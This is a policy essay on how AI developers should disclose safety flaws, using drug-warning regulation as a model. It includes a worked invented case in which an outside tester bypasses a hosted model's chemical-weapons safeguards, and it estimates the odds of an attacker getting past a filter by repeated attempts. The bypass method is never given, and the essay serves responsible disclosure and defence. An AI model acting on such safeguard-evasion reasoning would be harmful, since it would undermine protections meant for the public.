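Once an open-weight model has spread widely, its developer is much less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as The Indian Express explains in a report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese company planned to publish the model's weights by November 4, 2026. It first tried to make the model less useful to hackers by removing data about cyberattacks from its training.

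Moonshot says K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. Even with the precautions, K3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the results. A developer may have good reason to publish a model with these abilities, since the same skills help organizations secure their own software, but it can't undo the release if the test missed something.

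Open-weight models are the closest to drugs in this respect, because other people already have copies and the developer has to persuade them to stop using the model or be careful with it. A warning may be less effective for a model than for a drug. Patients finish their tablets and return to a doctor or pharmacist, who may have seen the new label. A company that downloads a model may run the same copy for years without contacting the developer again.

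Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could put a warning on the download page or remove the files. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought hosts should remove models likely to cause serious harm and alert regulators to those they could not take down. Neither a download-page warning nor removal affects copies people already have. Many users encounter an open-weight model inside another company's product, sometimes under another name. The institute recommended that such products show users which foundation model they contain. Without that information, a user can't tell whether a warning applies.

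The conflict between warning users and helping attackers is hardest to resolve when attackers can keep the old copy of a model, because waiting for the model to be repaired is then pointless. If the model gives bad medical advice, the developer should tell everyone. If it can break into a widely used program, the developer can first alert that program's maker privately, then describe the ability publicly once the program is fixed. If it can help with biological weapons, there may be no such fix, and a detailed public notice could remain dangerous for as long as copies exist. The developer could still tell officials what it knows and publish a general warning.

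### Models that keep changing

AI Now Institute contrasts a drug, "a fixed object," with AI systems that vary as their data and surroundings change.

This is a good argument for dating each statement and linking it to an exact version, but a weak one against correcting statements, since users have more reason to want current information when a product changes often. The drug system also handles some change. A company that alters its manufacturing process may have to file a supplement, and a drug can turn out to be dangerous in new patients even if its molecule has not changed.

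The FDA gives medical devices unique identifiers, which help investigators trace the cause of a reported harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a similar registry for the chips used to train AI. For safety notices, an identifier for each version of a model would be more useful, especially if it changed whenever the developer altered the safeguards or standing instructions. A hospital could then check whether the version it used on a given day had the fault described in a notice.

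Deciding who should issue a warning is harder. Suppose a hospital connects a developer's model to its patient records and the combined system recommends the wrong dose. The error could come from the model, the records, the hospital's instructions or the software that joins them. AI Now Institute points to a "cascading" approach from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, under which each company in the chain has duties suited to its stage and discloses the risks it could not evaluate. The developer would have to disclose that it had not tested dosing advice, so the hospital would know that it must run that test itself.

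Hospitals also need a way to notice when a system has deteriorated. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend separate statistical tests for changes in the data a model receives and for a decline in its performance. For instance, a hospital might start treating older patients without the model becoming less accurate. A drop from 900 of 1,000 scans read correctly last year to 850 of 1,000 this year would suggest a decline in performance, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Experts must check scans to establish the right answers, so Dolin and colleagues favor methods that need as few checked cases as possible.

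One review found plans for monitoring after release in only 9 percent of the AI health care tools registered with the FDA. These tools already have a regulator and usually a defined medical purpose, so they should be among the easiest AI products to monitor. Giving an agency like the FDA authority over general-purpose models would not by itself ensure that anyone monitored them after release.

### Flaws that several models share

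AI flaws are often "transferable," as Stanford HAI puts it, because models trained on similar data or built in similar ways can fail in similar ways. Drugs in the same class can also share a risk, which the FDA handles by writing to all the manufacturers at once. The 2025 flaw-reporting proposal included a coordination center that could pass a report from one AI developer to the others.

Finding out whether AI models share a flaw is usually quicker than finding out whether drugs share a risk. Researchers may need years of patient records to learn whether a second drug also damages the heart, but a tester with access to ten models can give them all the same prompt in an afternoon. Anthropic made this kind of comparison after the Fable 5 bypass.

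Whether other models share a fault can change who needs a warning. If only one model has the fault, its customers can switch to another, but switching gives no protection if every model has it. A notice that names only one model may then send people to a competitor with the same problem. The company that reports first could lose customers because it looked harder for faults than its rivals did. A joint notice would reduce that loss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions that some aviation reporting systems offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary safety reports.

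Coordinating disclosure becomes difficult when one company is slow. Suppose the same bypass works on five developers' models, and four developers block it within three days but the fifth needs three weeks. Publishing the details on day 4 would let attackers use them against the fifth company's model, but staying silent until day 21 would leave customers of all five without a warning in order to protect one company. The other four could publish a general notice on day 4 and withhold the method until day 21, but only if the notice did not make the method easy to guess.

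## How fast to disclose: a schedule worked through on one case

Timing is simpler when only one developer's model has the fault, as in this invented case. A large developer releases a hosted model on March 4, 2027. Its system card states that the safeguards block at least 99 percent of attempts to get help with chemical weapons. On Monday, May 3, 60 days after release, an outside tester reports a way around the safeguards that worked in 18 of 20 attempts. The developer knows of no one who has used this method to cause harm.

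May 3 is day 0. By then the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois are all in force.

### Which deadlines would start

The table's last column shows when each period would end if it started on May 3. The three drug rows give the dates that would apply if the model were a drug.

| Deadline | What starts it | Does this case start it? | Would end on |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, 24 hours | Discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | Day 1 |
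| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | No | Day 3 |
| California, 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident | No | Day 15 |
| EU code, 2 to 15 days | Learning that the model was involved in serious harm or a serious breach | No | Days 2 to 15 |
| EU code, updated model report | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Yes | No fixed day |
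| OpenAI, 6 or 12 business days | Staff putting a case of misalignment on one of the two tracks | Probably not | Day 8 or 16 |
| Drug company's 15-day report | Learning of a serious, unexpected reaction in a patient | No | Day 15 |
| CBE-0 label change | Reasonable evidence of a hazard | Yes | The day of filing |
| Label change the FDA requires | A letter from the FDA | Only if the FDA acts | Days 75 to 115 |

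Most of these deadlines depend on harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI "incidents" from "hazards," which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically generated entry, classifies the closure of a safety team as a hazard. The tester's finding would be a hazard too.

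The state laws come close to covering it. California lawmakers wrote that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge," according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same sentence. But discovering such a capability doesn't count as a critical safety incident in either state or in Illinois, whose law closely tracks theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

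This gap could matter even in an emergency. Suppose the developer's logs show that a customer obtained full instructions last week and is now asking where to buy the ingredients. The developer should call the police, but because nobody has been hurt, the 24-hour rule arguably doesn't require it to.

The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) uses the term "near miss" for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses, but it lists them among the reasons for updating a model report. Another listed reason, evidence that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate, fits this case better because the tester wasn't an attacker. The developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving the update. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model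 Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so two companies could treat a borderline case differently.

OpenAI's deadlines are for models that misbehave, but in this case a person tricked the model into helping. A drug company in a similar position would have the clearest duty to act. With good laboratory evidence of a grave hazard, it could add a warning through a CBE-0 supplement before any patient was hurt.

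### A possible schedule

| Day | Step | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Confirm that the bypass works | The tester, if the developer says it can't reproduce the result |
| 1 | Restrict the model | Customers whose harmless questions it now refuses |
| 3 | Tell officials | Officials who want more detail |
| 4 | Tell business customers that build on the model | Customers who want the method so they can test their own products |
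| 8 | Publish a short notice and amend the system card | The tester, if the wording is too mild, or officials who want a delay |
| 36, then every four weeks | Publish a progress update | The tester, if the repair is slow |
| Within 30 days of a lasting repair | Publish the full account | Other developers whose models have the same weakness |

### Confirming the finding and restricting the model

On day 0 the developer replies to the tester, asks for the transcripts, and saves the exact model, filters and standing instructions then in use. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants companies to keep such records before a serious incident happens because the early signs have often been lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. If the developer changes its filters without first saving the old version, it may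 never be able to check the tester's result.

Staff then run the method 100 times, and it works 87 times. If the card's figure of 99 percent held for this method, they would expect about one success. This check takes an afternoon. Finding out whether the answers would help someone make a weapon takes chemists perhaps two weeks. That question also matters legally, because all three states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is already publicly available.

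By the end of day 1, the developer should turn on a temporary filter that blocks the method and many related chemistry questions, without waiting for the chemists. It can narrow the filter later, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied.

Staff test the filter with 500 attempts, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, up to 0.6 percent of attempts could still get through. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in about 115 attempts (0.994^115 ≈ 0.5), so the developer should also suspend accounts that repeatedly set off the filter. If the filter had performed badly in the tests, the developer should have blocked the whole subject or withdrawn the model.

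Staff also need to search the past 60 days of logs, because "no known harm" is weak evidence until they do. If they link the model to an actual poisoning, the EU deadlines start. The state deadlines probably start only if the attack was on a catastrophic scale.

### Telling officials and business customers

Telling officials by day 3 is realistic because New York and Illinois already expect developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The first report can be incomplete, as it can under those states' laws. The National Law Review suggests running a simulated incident to check that staff recognize when they may have to report and can quickly reach the decision-makers.

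The three days should run from the date of the tester's report rather than from the developer's confirmation. The tester knows that date, so someone outside the company can check whether the developer was late.

The EU code's list for a first incident report would also work for a hazard:

- when the problem began and ended;
- what harm it caused, and to whom;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and the evidence for this;
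- what the developer has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that officials do.

Under "harm," the developer would write that it knows of none and state how much of the logs it has searched. A root cause analysis can come later.

It is less clear who should receive the report in the United States. A voluntary hazard report to California's Office of Emergency Services might not qualify for the confidentiality given to incident reports. The developer should therefore leave the method out of anything it sends that office and give the method separately to a body that can test it, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Europe, the developer can write to the AI Office before finishing the updated model report, which requires a full new risk assessment.

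The tester may also need someone else to report to if the developer stalls. OpenAI's policy on flaws in other organizations' software allows the company to contact computer emergency response teams or the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, without the software maker's consent. An outside tester could take the same approach with an AI developer.

Business customers learn of the problem on day 4, a Friday. Some run the model with their own filters or keep their own logs. Others will have seen their products start to fail. A tutoring company, for example, may have been getting refusals to ordinary chemistry questions since Tuesday. The notice should give the affected versions and dates, the subjects the filter blocks, the general kind of conversation to look for in their logs, and a person to contact. Because the notice goes to thousands of recipients, the developer must assume it will leak and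 leave out the method.

The EU code's transparency chapter might not get this news to customers as quickly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer must keep its documentation current and, within 14 days, supply the information that companies building on the model need. It must also publish contact details so those companies can request documents, but a company that hasn't heard of the bypass has no reason to request them.

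### The public notice and the system card

Day 8 is six business days after the tester's report. If the developer published a notice on day 1, before staff had properly tested the new filter, attackers would learn that the safeguards could fail. Waiting for a lasting repair would leave the false figure of 99 percent on the card for however long the repair took.

The publication date should not depend on whether the filter works. If the filter is still failing on day 8, the developer should block the subject completely and publish anyway. Officials could ask in writing for a delay of up to a week, for example to protect a police investigation, and the developer would disclose the delay afterward. If the method appears online before the publication date, the developer should publish at once.

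The notice can be a few sentences long. It should state what kind of safeguard failed, which product and dates are affected, what the developer has done, whether it knows of any harm, and when it will next report. It should also tell ordinary users that they don't need to do anything.

The system card needs its own correction, because a company choosing a model in July may never see a notice from May. As with a CBE-0 supplement, the correction takes effect before anyone has finished arguing about the wording. The EU code requires each updated model report to include a changelog with a version number, the date, and how and why the report changed. A similar entry on the card might read:

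> Version 1.3, dated May 11, 2027, corrects the section on chemical weapons safeguards, which inaccurately said that the safeguards block at least 99 percent of attempts. On May 3 an outside tester reported a method that worked in 18 of 20 attempts, and the developer's staff then succeeded with it in 87 of 100. All versions served from March 4 to May 4 are affected. A temporary filter has stopped all 500 test attempts but also refuses some ordinary chemistry questions. Chemists have not yet determined whether the answers would work in practice. A search of all logs since release found no misuse. This entry omits the method because it could help an attacker. The next update is due on June 8.

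The entry repeats the old claim so that anyone who relied on it can recognize it, and explains what is missing. SB 53 has a similar rule for the documents it requires. A developer may remove details to protect public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years and, where it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

The progress updates follow the EU code's four-week interval for unresolved incidents. The code allows the final report to come up to 60 days after an incident is resolved, but 30 days seems achievable for a bypass like this one. Anthropic published its full account of the Fable 5 bypass 18 days after it suspended the model, and OpenAI published its technical report on the much more complicated Hugging Face attack 36 days after first disclosing its role.

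If a lasting repair is in place by May 24, the full account is due by June 23. It should explain how the method worked in general terms, why the tests before release missed it, what the developer found in the logs, and when the developer took each step. It should still leave out the prompt if the same method works on other companies' models.

### Settling disagreements

A drug company can argue with the FDA over a required warning before doctors see it, but the AI developer and the tester can settle their disagreements after the notice appears, because most are quick to check. If they report different success rates, an outside evaluator can run the method 100 times on the saved version. Until the evaluator has done so, the restriction stays in place and the notice gives both figures.

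A disagreement about whether the answers are dangerous is harder to settle and may require experts with security clearances, who can't explain their reasoning in public. Readers of the notice could then learn only that the experts disagree. After day 8 the tester should be free to publish a separate statement that leaves out the method. This would give the developer a reason not to play down the finding, though a tester trying to build a reputation may have a reason to exaggerate it.

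### How the schedule compares with published deadlines

Kai Chen of OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that he hoped the company's voluntary disclosures would help shape shared standards and regulations. For now, the closest thing to a common benchmark is the EU code's set of deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, cites those deadlines. Under the schedule in this section, officials would hear on day 3, near the short end of the code's 2-to-15-day range, and the full account would come out in half the time the code allows.

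But those deadlines are for telling authorities about harm, so they offer little support for telling the public about a hazard on day 8. The best precedent for that date is OpenAI's promise, which covers a different kind of problem and has no legal force.

One could also reasonably argue for waiting longer in this case, because most users can do nothing about a chemical weapons bypass and a few extra days of silence would do them little harm. The main reasons to publish are to correct a false claim and to let outsiders check the repair. If the tester had instead found that the model recommended dangerous drug doses, users could protect themselves immediately, so the public notice should come on day 1, before the developer finished its report to officials.

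### The same case with an open-weight model

Suppose the developer had published the model's weights on March 4. Anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, so finding a way around them would be no surprise. The tester's finding would be serious if it disproved the card's claim that the model knew too little to help with a weapon even without safeguards.

Confirming the result would be easier in one respect, because a downloaded file doesn't change and the tester and the developer can be sure they are running the same version. But the chemists' work would be more urgent, because the developer can't block the answers on other people's computers in the meantime.

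Officials should hear on day 1 instead of day 3, because they may need time for precautions that don't involve the model, such as asking chemical suppliers to watch for unusual orders. The developer can then ask hosting sites to remove the files, and ask companies that run the model on their own servers to add filters.

When the files are removed, people will ask why, and some will look for copies elsewhere. The developer should therefore publish its short notice when it removes the files, perhaps on day 4, after officials have had three days to object. Officials might prefer a quiet removal if only a few hundred people have downloaded the model. After a million downloads, removal would achieve little, and a detailed notice would mainly tell attackers which model to find.

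The public notice would include the notice to business customers, because the developer may not know who uses its model. The dated entry should appear on the download page as well as in the system card. It should include a digital fingerprint of each affected file, so a company with a renamed copy can check whether it has the same model.

The developer can't repair existing copies, so it also can't wait for a repair before publishing the full account. By day 60 (July 2), it could explain how its tests missed the ability, while withholding the dangerous details indefinitely.

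### The same case if the finding proves wrong

Now suppose the model is hosted again and everything happens as in the original case until day 14. The chemists then report that the answers obtained through the bypass were not dangerous, because the instructions contain a mistake that makes them useless and the correct parts are in ordinary textbooks.

By then officials, customers and the public have heard about the problem. On day 15 the developer narrows the filter so that the model answers harmless chemistry questions again. The developer keeps blocking the bypass, because the same method might get dangerous answers on another subject. It also sends a correction to everyone who received the original notice.

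The system card gets a new entry, version 1.4, dated May 18, with the chemists' conclusion. Version 1.3 stays in the record so that a customer who stopped using the model because of it can see what changed. Version 1.3 also limits the damage because it included the caveat that chemists had not yet determined whether the answers would work, though some news reports will probably have left that out.

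If the temporary filter refused 20,000 harmless questions a day, the mistake would have caused 280,000 refusals in two weeks. Those refusals would have done harm, particularly to companies whose products depend on the model, but they would have ended far sooner than varenicline's boxed warning did.

A developer has an interest in concluding that a damaging report was wrong. As with a drug label, it should be able to add a warning on its own but need someone else's agreement to withdraw one, either the tester's or an outside evaluator's. Getting an outside opinion within ten business days would be much less demanding than running a new clinical trial. If the tester still disagreed, the entry would record the disagreement.

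If the chemists had finished by day 2, the developer would not have needed to warn anyone about weapons. It would still have had to correct the card, because the safeguards blocked fewer than 99 percent of attempts. The card would have needed no change only if staff and an outside evaluator had both failed to reproduce the bypass. Even then, the developer should keep its test records in case the tester comes back with better evidence.
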